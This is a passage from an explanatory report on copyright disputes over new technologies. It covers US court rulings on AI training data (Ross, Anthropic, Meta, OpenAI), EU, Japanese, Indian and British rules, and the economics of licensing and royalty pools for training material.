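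Congress was already working on these reforms before the court losses, however. It was holding hearings on piano rolls in 1906, it had been revising the copyright statute since 1955, and both houses had passed a radio bill months before the Tribune sued. The losses did change the bargaining. In Wu's account, the music publishers knew by 1908 that neither the courts nor Congress was likely to give them a full veto, but the roll makers still feared that one of them might, so both sides could accept a two-cent royalty.

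Congress has also become less likely to help owners who lose in court. The film studios got no royalty after the Betamax ruling, record companies got no levy on MP3 players after losing in 1999, and authors have had nothing from Congress since Google won the Google Books case. Owners of recordings lost in 1940 and waited 55 years for a digital performance right. Owners who lose in court need a new law, and their prospects are good only if Congress is already writing one.

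Owners can also lose their veto after winning in court. Songwriters won nearly every important radio case, but a court can now set their price because the stations eventually persuaded the Justice Department to seek limits that Congress had refused to impose.

### Speculative harm against working licenses

Samuelson draws several lessons from the copyright disputes. Courts look for real harm to a market, or a meaningful likelihood of it, and speculative claims usually fail, as they did against Sony and Google. A large number of copies does not prove harm. If a market for permission cannot practically form, there may be no lost fees to count. A plaintiff's willingness to sell a license does not mean the defendant needs one. Samuelson adds that other people's purchases don't prove a license is needed either, citing *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). The Ninth Circuit held that Accolade made fair use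 of Sega's software when it copied the software to work out how to make compatible games, even though other game makers had taken licenses.

Copyright owners have long objected to having to prove harm. David Ladd, then head of the Copyright Office, wrote in 1982 that this requirement was the "assault weapon" against copyright, in a passage Samuelson quotes. He was worried about library photocopying, home video and home taping. His worry about video proved misplaced, but he had a point that requiring proof leaves owners at risk while the harm is uncertain. If a court won't act until they prove harm, a new industry may be too popular to stop by the time they have the figures to do so.

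The opposing reading is that the fair use defense fails when a workable license is available. On this view, the publishers beat Texaco, the copy shops and the Internet Archive because each could easily have paid, while the owners who sued Sony and Google lost because there was nobody to pay. This reading has the advantage of explaining *Texaco*, where the evidence of lost sales was poor.

The two readings predict the same winner in most of the cases. They predict different winners only when a license is on sale and the owners cannot prove many lost sales. That was the situation in Texaco, Internet Archive and Georgia State, and to some extent in the copy shop cases, although there the publishers could show that the shops' competitors were paying them. The owners won three of the four. That favors the opposing reading, but it does not hold as a rule, because in Georgia State a license counted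 only if the publisher sold one for digital excerpts of that book.

All four fit a narrower version, in which lost fees count when owners already sell permission for the same use and the copy substitutes for what they sell. This version doesn't solve the circularity problem.

### Objections to forecasting from the record

With only thirteen disputes, four possible endings and seven candidate predictors, some combination would fit well by luck. The disputes are also not independent, because one statute ended two of them in 1976 and judges in later cases relied on earlier ones. The median duration, measured from the first suit, is fairly stable, staying between 9 and 13 years when any single dispute is left out. But the full range, from 1 to 34 years, is a better guide to how wrong a forecast could be.

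The record is more useful for ruling out general claims, such as that owners always adapt and profit (some musicians get nothing from radio) or that new technologies always win (Napster lost in court).

The table favors technologies that succeeded and lawsuits that produced rulings, because people remember those. Including failures such as Napster helps, but the table still leaves out products that companies withdrew before a judge saw them. Lee gives the example of Amazon's Kindle, an electronic book reader that could read text aloud. After copyright owners objected, Amazon agreed to switch the feature off for each book unless its copyright owner allowed it. The owners got their veto without a court ruling, so there is no case to count. The table therefore probably understates how often a threat alone settled a dispute.

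The hardest objection to answer is that the rights differ. The Constitution protected landowners, would-be owners of frequencies had almost no legal protection, and copyright owners have only the rights that Congress gives them. Both medians stay at 26 and 10 years when the aircraft and frequency disputes are left out, so the durations don't depend on mixing land with copyright. The outcomes do, because a copyright owner who loses a fair use case cannot count on the kind of payment that the Causbys received.

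Even within copyright, the older cases may be poor guides. Composers lost the piano roll case and producers lost the cable cases because of gaps in the definitions of "copy" and "perform", and the 1976 act closed both gaps. Since then most of the big disputes have depended on fair use. It was the main question, or one of them, in six of the thirteen disputes, counting the library case, which Congress later settled. Users won the cases on library photocopying, home video and book search, and owners won those on company photocopying, file sharing and the Internet Archive's lending.

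## AI training data in the American courts

Lawsuits over AI training depend on fair use too, and three rulings have shaped the argument so far. In June 2025 two trial judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, that Anthropic and Meta could train language models on books, but the second judge thought the first had brushed aside the most important question. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal start-up that had closed five years earlier. A much larger case in New York, against OpenAI and Microsoft, is still undecided.

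### Westlaw's headnotes

Nobody owns the text of American court opinions. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, adds headnotes that briefly summarize each legal point in an opinion and link to the relevant passage. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross to build a search engine that would take a question in plain English and return the most relevant passages from about ten million opinions.

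To train its software to recognize good answers, Ross hired a contractor that produced about 25,000 memos. Each posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the passages they labeled great were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the same headnote. Ross so obtained both the wording of Westlaw's editors and their judgment about which passage answers which question.

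Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the Delaware trial court, left fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* to a jury in 2023 and then changed his mind. In his February 2025 opinion, quoted in Sookman (2025), he said he had once thought Ross might be creating a new kind of research platform that would not substitute for Westlaw. He now thought Ross's copying harmed the obvious market for legal research platforms and an obvious potential market for data to train legal AI. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found little explanation of why Google could copy whole books to build a search tool but Ross could not copy headnotes to build one.

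Ross's own expert picked out 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely matched the memo questions and differed from the opinions. Bibas compared each headnote with the question and the opinion, and ruled on 2,243 of them. The two sides then asked for an early appeal on whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether the copying was fair.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the Third Circuit, called *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She required only a minimal creative spark for originality. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her finding that the editors showed that spark by choosing enough facts and reasoning for each headnote to stand on its own. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine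 that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force, since there are few ways to state a judge's holding accurately in a sentence or two.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the court's reasoning on fair use. Ross argued that its customers never saw the headnotes because it used them only in training. The court agreed that this arguably made the purpose slightly different. But Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that does the same, so the court called the use "minimally transformative, at best".

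The nature of the work slightly favored Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. On the amount taken, Ross pointed out that it had used less than a tenth of 1 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court thought each headnote was a complete work, and that Ross didn't need any of them because it could have written its questions from the opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. It rejected Ross's reliance on cases like *Sega* for the same reason, since the copying in those cases had been necessary.

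The market harm factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. The evidence was unusually clear. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. In its *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025), Thomson Reuters also claimed harm to its licensing and to a market for training material. Those claims raise the circularity problem, but the evidence of substitution does not, because losing a Westlaw subscription harms Thomson Reuters whether or not anyone sells training data.

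Ross's software did not write text of its own, and the court pointed out that it was not generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with copyright owners on how that reasoning applies to those cases.

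The court's refusal to treat training as a purpose in itself is the part of the ruling most likely to carry over. For a chatbot, that would mean asking what people use it for, and the answer varies. Someone who asks for a summary of this morning's news might otherwise have read a newspaper, which is fairly close to how Ross competed with Westlaw. Someone who asks the same chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula is not using it in place of a novel it was trained on.

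### Building codes copied word for word

On April 7, 2026, five months before the Ross ruling, the same court ruled for UpCodes, a company that had copied far more openly. UpCodes runs a searchable database of building codes, many of which incorporate technical standards written by ASTM, a nonprofit that owns the copyright in its standards and sells copies. UpCodes published the standards in full, and ASTM asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the publication until a trial.

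The trial judge refused, and the Third Circuit affirmed. According to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the trial judge had found that UpCodes' purpose, public access to the law, was transformative even though the company was partly seeking profit. The judge also found that standards that had become law were mainly factual, that copying all of a standard was reasonable when the law had adopted all of it, and that the evidence of harm to ASTM's sales was equivocal at best.

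At the June argument, Ross's lawyer began by asking the judges to reverse based on *UpCodes* alone (Third Circuit, 2026). If one company could republish entire copyrighted standards, he could reasonably ask why Ross could not use summaries that no customer ever saw.

The law firm Sterne Kessler noticed the weakness in this reasoning before the court ruled. UpCodes had told readers "only what the law is", whereas a headnote is an editor's description of the law and isn't binding. ASTM had also failed to prove that it was losing its market, but Thomson Reuters seemed to have concrete evidence of such a loss. Ross conceded at oral argument that, at some level, its product and Westlaw were the same to a user.

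The amount of visible copying mattered little in either case. UpCodes won even though it showed its users every word it copied and Ross showed its users none. But the *UpCodes* ruling was preliminary. The court decided only that the company would probably succeed, so ASTM could still produce better evidence of harm.

### Books bought and books pirated

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and spent millions of dollars on printed books, many of them secondhand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic put the pirated and scanned copies in a permanent digital library, from which its engineers chose books for training.

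In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over copying inside the company. They did not claim that Claude had ever given a user a copy of their books. On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on each use separately.

Judge Alsup held that training was fair use. He called it exceedingly transformative and compared the model to a reader who learns from books in order to write something different. The second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, favored the authors because their books were expressive. On the third, the amount copied, he accepted that Anthropic had needed to copy whole books, and he gave weight to the public's inability to read the copies.

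The authors argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that this was like complaining that teaching children to write well produces competing books, and that copyright does not protect authors from such competition. He also rejected their claim to lost license fees, because he did not think copyright entitled them to a market for training licenses.

Alsup found that scanning the purchased books was also fair, because Anthropic had bought each copy, replaced it with a digital one that took up less space and was easier to search, and not passed the scans to anyone else. He did not think publishers were entitled to sell Anthropic an electronic edition as well, though they might have preferred to.

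Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use. Each download replaced a purchase that Anthropic could have made. Anthropic had also kept pirated copies after deciding not to train on them, which made it hard to argue that it had copied them only for training. Alsup doubted that any developer could justify taking books from a pirate site when it could have bought them, whatever it did with them later. He sent the claims over the pirated copies to trial, and Anthropic settled before the trial began.

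Under this ruling, a developer can train on a book for the price of one copy. The author receives a normal royalty if the copy is new and nothing if it is secondhand, which is much less than a license fee in either case. But the ruling gives some owners a kind of veto, because a developer cannot buy a copy of a work that nobody sells to the public.

### The flood of competing books

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had discussed licensing books from publishers, but dropped the idea and downloaded books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* on June 25, 2025, but said that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

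Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative and that copying whole books was reasonable for that purpose. He differed on piracy, judging Meta's downloads by what Meta meant to do with the books, so their source did not decide the case by itself. A drawback of Alsup's approach is that it separates steps the developer took for a single purpose. Chhabria's approach gives a company little reason to buy books it can pirate.

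Chhabria considered three ways training might harm the authors' market. The first was that Llama might reproduce their books, but even prompts designed to extract the text had produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. The second was that the authors lost license fees, an argument he dismissed as circular.

The third was market dilution, the theory that AI outputs harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even when no output copies a protected book. Chhabria thought authors would often win on this theory. A person with a language model can produce an enormous number of novels in a small fraction of the time it would otherwise take to write one, so he thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was inapt. He thought readers of a famous novelist would probably stay loyal, but typical romance and spy novels could lose a large part of their market, and an unknown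 writer might never get noticed. He also thought news could suffer badly.

The thirteen authors had barely raised dilution and had offered no useful evidence of it, while Meta's economist had found no effect on their sales. Chhabria therefore had to rule against them. The decision bound only those thirteen authors, and he wrote that it did not mean Meta's training was lawful.

| Fair use factor | *Ross* | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey* |
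|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Owner | Developer | Authors | Developer |
| Nature of the work | Developer, slightly | Authors | Authors | Authors |
| Amount taken | Owner | Developer | Authors | Developer |
| Market harm | Owner, because of substitution | Developer | Authors, because of lost sales | Developer, for lack of evidence |
| Result | Not fair | Fair | Not fair | Fair |

In each column, the side that won on both purpose and market harm won the case. The nature of the work did not change any of the results.

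Chhabria's theory has support in the text of the statute, which tells courts to consider the effect of "the use" on the market for the work. The use is the copying, and if copying a million novels produces a model that ruins the market for novels, it's odd to ignore that harm because the model never repeats a sentence. The objection is that copyright has never protected anyone from competition as such. Any novelist may read every detective story in print and write a better one. The older authors have no claim for the readers they lose, because they do not own the genre, just as authors did not own the facts in Google's snippets.

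Proof is another problem. An author would have to show that AI books took sales from human ones, and that the model writes well enough to do so because it trained on copyrighted books. A developer could reply that a model trained only on old books and licensed text would have flooded the market anyway. But if the copyrighted books made so little difference, the developer would struggle to claim that copying them was necessary, and the Third Circuit did not excuse copying that was merely easy.

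### Conflicting advice from Washington

The Copyright Office had accepted the dilution theory in its May 2025 report, about six weeks before Chhabria did. It conceded that the theory was untested, but thought the speed and scale at which models generate material posed a serious risk to the markets for the kinds of work they were trained on. It also counted lost license fees as market harm wherever a licensing market exists or is likely to develop.

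The office expected training on a large and varied collection of works to be transformative in many cases. It thought noncommercial research was likely to be fair use if its outputs contained none of the works. Fair use was unlikely to cover a developer that copied expressive works from pirate sources to generate competing material when it could reasonably have bought a license. The office thought that commercial use of vast amounts of copyrighted work to compete with the originals went "beyond established fair use boundaries", especially when the developer had obtained the works illegally. Unlike Alsup, it did not accept that a model learns as a person does, since people keep only imperfect memories of what they read. It also thought retrieval was less likely to be transformative than training.

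On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department sided with the developers in a statement supporting fair use for AI training. Ross told the Third Circuit about the department's position. According to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, Thomson Reuters replied that the position did not help Ross's defense, and the court ruled for Thomson Reuters at the end of the month.

Neither document binds a judge. The Copyright Office had the advantage of a long public inquiry. The Justice Department speaks for the current administration, and courts have not been especially deferential to the government's positions on new technologies. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that flights over the Causbys' farm took none of their property, and in 1968 it declined the compromise government lawyers proposed for cable television.

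### The case before Judge Stein

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen such suits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, under the name *In re OpenAI*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use and related claims without a trial.

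*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) summarizes the central disagreement. OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from works without reproducing them. The publishers say the companies copied the works without a license and used them to make competing products.

OpenAI's argument against the news publishers relies on how seldom its models repeat an article. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The figure helps OpenAI a great deal if Judge Stein asks whether ChatGPT is a way to read the Times for free. It helps much less if he asks whether people who get a summary in new wording stop visiting the newspaper's site, because a search for verbatim text would not find those summaries.

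According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue in their brief that training on their articles and retrieving them to answer questions are both unfair. They also deny that they gave an implied license, meaning permission that a court infers from an owner's behavior. A claim of implied license could rest on a publisher having put its articles on the open web, but it is harder to make against publishers that sell subscriptions.

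On November 6 Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and organizations outside the lawsuit. The News/Media Alliance, a trade association of publishers, filed one for the plaintiffs. OpenAI quoted 20 briefs in its favor, including the government's, and Rijo reports that several of the briefs attack market dilution. The authors need that theory more than the newspapers do, since many people ask a chatbot what happened today but hardly anyone would ask it for the text of a particular novel. The court has also struck a study of book displacement from the case, which leaves less evidence of market dilution, an issue on which the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had almost none.

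By November 24 both sides had finished their briefs in the authors' case. Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) explains that Stein would schedule a hearing and then decide on a factual record the parties have agreed on. That should produce a fuller ruling than *Kadrey*, where the judge thought the authors had made the wrong arguments.

### Which precedents fit

Stein must follow the Second Circuit, which decided *Texaco*, Google Books and the Internet Archive case, but not the two California judges or the Third Circuit. The Second Circuit's earlier rulings on photocopying and library scans therefore carry more weight in his court than the recent rulings on AI.

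Google Books is the AI developers' best precedent because machines processed whole books in that case too, and nobody read them through. It helps developers less on outputs, since Judge Leval relied on the limits that kept Google's snippets from replacing the books. Even with those limits, he wrote that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use". The Third Circuit distinguished Google Books partly because Google's tool could send a reader to buy the book, while Ross's tool was meant to keep lawyers away from Westlaw. A chatbot that fully answers a question about the news sends fewer readers to the newspaper than a list of links would.

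The Betamax case, *Sony*, is of limited help to AI developers. Its best-known rule protects companies whose customers do the copying, but an AI developer makes the training copies itself. In the Ross appeal, Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025) argued in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* that *Sony* and the software cases were distinguishable. Developers can still use the Court's refusal to act on guesses about future losses. But *Sony* put the burden of proof on the studios because home taping was noncommercial, and OpenAI sells subscriptions. The Second Circuit has since put the burden on the defendant even when it was a nonprofit, the Internet Archive.

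Williams & Wilkins, the 1973 decision on medical photocopying, helps developers because the court excused the copying of whole articles when the publisher had not proved a loss. A photocopied article is also a closer substitute for a journal than a training copy is, so if the libraries' copying was fair, the case for training might be stronger. But the libraries were public bodies, and the decision has had almost no authority since the Supreme Court split evenly on it. Its lasting contribution is the footnote on circularity, and both California judges reached much the same conclusion about training licenses.

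The owners can answer that footnote with *Texaco*. Stein must apply its test, under which lost fees count if a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. OpenAI has signed licenses with several news publishers, which is good evidence that such a market is at least possible. The facts differ somewhat, though, because companies could already buy permission to photocopy journals when Texaco's scientists were copying articles, while hardly anyone sold training licenses when OpenAI collected much of the data for its early models. Many of the later deals came after the lawsuits had begun, so Judge Jacobs's complaint in *Texaco*, that a market for permission grows because people fear losing in court, applies with more force here. Texaco's engineer also kept articles to read them, as journal readers normally do, whereas OpenAI used text to train models.

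The owners' case under *Texaco* is therefore strongest for retrieval of news. Publishers sell permission for that use, and the chatbot's answer can replace a visit to their site. The Copyright Office, the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Ross* and the Second Circuit's in the Internet Archive case all support the owners here. Their case is weakest for training on a novel that the model never repeats, where the authors must persuade Stein that either a young licensing market or dilution counts. He could easily rule for the publishers on retrieval and for OpenAI on training, and the loser on each could appeal to the Second Circuit.

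## Statutes and licenses for AI training data

Judge Stein can decide only whether OpenAI and Microsoft infringed copyrights under current American law. Other governments have written new rules for AI training or tried to. Japan lets developers train on most works free of charge, and the European Union does the same unless the owner objects. An Indian committee wants developers to pay a fixed royalty that owners would have to accept. Britain studied four options and has not chosen one. No government has taken over the training data itself, as the United States did with the radio spectrum.

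### Free training in Japan

Japan amended its copyright act in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work as long as the purpose is not for them or anyone else to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it. Computing patterns from a million novels doesn't count as enjoyment, though reading one does. The exception covers commercial developers, and an author can't opt out just by objecting.

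Japan's copyright exception for data analysis does not cover uses that unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In 2024 guidance, the Agency for Cultural Affairs gave the example of copying a database that its owner sells for machine analysis. This is close to the reasoning in *Texaco*, where the publishers won largely because they already sold licenses for the kind of copying Texaco had done without one. The guidance also excludes training meant to make a model reproduce the expression in particular works, because one purpose of that training is to let people enjoy the expression.

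Singapore adopted a similar exception in 2021 and bars copyright owners from overriding it by contract. These exceptions have not ended every dispute. In August 2025 the Japanese newspaper companies Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi sued the search company Perplexity over articles that it retrieved to answer users' questions.

### How to say no in Europe

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has an exception for "text and data mining", which it defines as any automated technique for analyzing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Under Article 4, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose, even commercially, unless the owner has reserved the right "in an appropriate manner", which for online material means in a machine-readable form. Owners cannot opt out of a separate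 exception for research organizations and cultural institutions.

The most common form of reservation is robots.txt, a short website file that lists which pages each automated crawler may fetch. The conference slides *Copyright and wrong* also mention HTTP headers (instructions that a server sends along with a page), metadata inside the file, and license terms. There has been disagreement over whether a sentence in ordinary English or German is enough. A photographer relied partly on a website's written terms when he sued LAION, a German nonprofit that compiled the picture links used to train Stable Diffusion. He lost again on appeal in Hamburg in December 2025, when the court held that he had not shown that software available in 2021 could have interpreted those terms. According to the law firm Garrigues, the ruling raised the technical standard without giving owners a common format, and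 the European Commission has consulted on protocols that would supply one.

A robots.txt file applies only to the website that hosts it. Novelists do not control the file on sites that post pirated copies of their books, and photographers do not control it on sites that repost their pictures. A reservation made today also does not affect copies that developers have already collected.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds some enforcement but gives nobody a right to payment. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to adopt a policy for respecting reservations and publish a summary of their training data. According to the act's preamble, the policy should apply wherever the training took place. The Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026. However, under its template for the summary, companies list the main web domains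 they scraped but not individual works, so most authors still cannot find out whether a particular book was used.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, has its first case about generative AI. The case involves Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites with free articles and advertising. In July 2023, one of them reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarize the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer included the dimensions of a special pool and the worries of local critics, neither of which was in the article.

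The press publisher Like Company sued Google in Budapest. It relied on a newer right that the 2019 directive gave press publishers over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU Court of Justice in April 2025, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Court of Justice heard arguments in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

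On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion. He considered the training questions hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, but he answered them anyway. In his view, training involves reproducing protected works, and the mining exception generally permits it. He said some of these views were provisional.

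Advocate General Szpunar was less generous about retrieval. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) sets out his test. A chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, because the publisher's right protects only how the article expresses them. An answer can infringe if the chatbot got the article by bypassing a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer reuses the article's expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model, or if it has not taken credible measures to prevent it. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles on the open web have agreed to this use. Like Company's example probably doesn't meet the test for infringement, as Rijo notes, since the chatbot invented most of the dolphin story.

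The judges have not yet ruled and don't have to follow the opinion. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, had urged them to be cautious with a case that could define the limits of training for the whole EU.

A right to refuse is of little use to a publisher that would lose too much by exercising it. The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel counted 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), he objects most to the assumption that publishers can bargain with Google. No competition authority has found that they can. In December 2025 the Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether publishers can keep their articles out of Google's AI answers without losing their place in its search results.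 If they cannot, the EU's rule is close to free use in practice, even though it gives publishers a legal right to refuse.

### India's price without a veto

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) appointed a committee in April 2025 to recommend a rule for AI training. Most of the technology companies it consulted wanted an exception that would let them train for free, while the content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licenses. In DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), the committee instead proposed letting developers train on any work to which they had lawful access, without allowing owners to withhold their works. Developers would pay a percentage of the revenue from their models to a single nonprofit collecting body. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, which courts could review.

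Under the proposal, member societies for each class of work, such as music or books, would distribute the royalties to creators, including those who had not joined. According to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, the royalties would apply retrospectively. Legal Service India reports that they would be a percentage of global revenue, and that developers would owe nothing until a model earned money.

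The committee rejected the European approach because small creators often don't know that they can opt out and can't tell whether a developer has obeyed. An opt-out stored in a file's metadata is also lost once somebody strips the metadata. These are good objections, but the committee's scheme has a similar weakness, because creators must register their works to be paid and the same creators may not know that they need to. Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception with a machine-readable opt-out.

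No bill has followed. The committee had promised a second paper, on authorship and liability for outputs, by February 2026, but the Hindustan Times article *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the paper was not ready.

Meanwhile, a court gave developers a better result than the committee had offered. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI in Delhi for training on its articles, and on July 24, 2026, Justice Amit Bansal refused a temporary injunction. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains that he provisionally treated the copying as fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use, and that this does not bind the court at trial. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* quotes his reasoning that building a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required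 licenses from many sources. This is an argument against letting copyright owners veto training, but not against the committee's plan, under which a developer would need only one license.

An Indian-style license might not be lawful in Europe, at least for newspapers. Belgian law makes online services negotiate with press publishers under official supervision. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion of the Advocate General at the Court* (2026), published on November 19, Szpunar accepted such a procedure in principle. But he thought that publishers must remain free to refuse the use or allow it without payment, and that neither side may be forced to sign.

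### Britain waits

British law has a mining exception only for noncommercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain needs permission. In December 2024 the government proposed moving to the European rule, and many musicians and writers protested. A statute then required it to report to Parliament. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on March 18 and compared four options, which DLA Piper (2026) lists:

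- keep the present law;
- require a license in all cases;
- create a broad exception with no opt-out;
- create a broad exception with an opt-out and transparency rules.

The government endorsed none of them and dropped its earlier preference for the last, citing thin evidence and the differences between other countries' rules. The House of Lords had just recommended a licensing-first approach and mandatory disclosure of training data, according to HSF Kramer's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*. The government chose instead to gather more evidence and let industry licensing develop, so British owners keep their veto for now.

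Developers can easily avoid that veto by training abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the training of Stable Diffusion, but dropped that part of its claim during the 2025 trial because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. Any strict national rule can be avoided in the same way. India's reported levy on global revenue and the AI Act's requirement that developers have a copyright policy are both meant to cover training that takes place abroad.

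### What developers have paid for

Developers have signed licenses even where no statute requires them. Most of the prices are known only from press reports or company filings:

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | over $250 million in five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Reddit | Google and others | contracts worth $203 million in total, over two to three years |
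| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years, half of it to the author |
| Photobucket | offers from several developers | 5 cents to $1 a photo |

These figures do not show what permission to train is worth on its own. News contracts usually also cover displaying articles in chatbot answers, and buyers get clean files and a steady supply of new material. Some of the price is probably insurance against a lawsuit. The Copyright Clearance Center and similar bodies now offer AI licenses, but Samuelson points out that they can supply only permission, so developers, who need the data itself, go to publishers.

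The market therefore leaves out people who own a few works and cannot deliver them in bulk, such as bloggers, illustrators and self-published novelists. Reddit licenses its users' posts and pays the users nothing. Some academic publishers have sold access to scholarly books and articles without asking the authors. HarperCollins asked authors first and let them decline.

Book contracts signed before anyone thought of AI often don't say who may sell training rights, which makes even a willing publisher's position uncertain.

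### Three kinds of collective license

In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office preferred to let the private licensing market develop without government intervention. Copyright owners can license their work directly or through a voluntary collective that works roughly as ASCAP does for songs.

If the market failed for a particular kind of work, the office would first consider extended collective licensing, which the Nordic countries have used for decades. The government authorizes a body that already represents many owners in a field to license all works in that field. Owners who never joined are included and paid, but they can opt out. Compulsory licensing goes further because no owner can opt out. According to Lowenstein Sandler's (2026) summary of the report, the office considers compulsory licensing a significant departure from owners' rights that only a clear market failure would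 justify.

Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, fought her removal in court, and on June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court left in place an order that lets her stay while the case continues. She could now publish the report in final form, which may give it more weight.

### Dividing a royalty pool

Suppose a compulsory license requires a developer that earns $10 billion a year from its models to pay a 2 percent royalty, or $200 million. If the collecting body keeps 15 percent for its costs, $170 million is left for the owners. How much each owner gets depends mainly on how many works the money is divided among.

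| Method of division | Payment per year |
|---|---|
| Equally among 10 million registered books, and nothing else | $17 a book |
| By length, across 10 trillion words of training text | $1.70 for a novel of 100,000 words, 1.4 cents for a news article of 800 |
| Equally among 250 billion web pages | less than a tenth of a cent a page |

Meta used about ten trillion words for its Llama 3 models in 2024. If five developers of this size paid in, each figure would be five times as large, and the novelist paid by length would get $8.50 a year. A collecting body that spent $10 to confirm who owned the novel would lose money on it in the first year. For this reason, Samuelson expects transaction costs to far exceed the payouts.

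Anthropic's settlement with book authors paid $1.5 billion for an estimated 500,000 books, or $3,000 each. It compensated authors for pirated copies and did not license future training. At that rate, the 10 million books in the example would cost $30 billion, equal to three years of the developer's revenue.

Even a 20 percent rate would give the novelist only $17 a year from one developer. A pool can pay individuals meaningful sums only if it covers a limited class of works or weights them by value, and nobody has a good way to weight them. ASCAP can count how often a station plays a song, but a language model uses all of its training data at once for each answer, and researchers can only roughly estimate how much any one work contributed.

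### For and against a compulsory license

The best argument for a compulsory license is that developers would not have to bargain with every owner, which is the argument Calabresi and Melamed made about Guidacres. The license would also pay people whom the private market ignores, and give developers the legal certainty that six years of litigation have not provided. Small developers could train on the same works as large ones, because exclusive contracts with publishers would no longer shut them out.

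But even if the law sets a price so that nobody has to bargain, somebody still has to know whom to pay. Much of what developers train on has no ownership record, and outside music there is almost no system of collecting societies to build on. Piano roll makers and cable companies knew which songs or stations they were using, and the number of owners was manageable.

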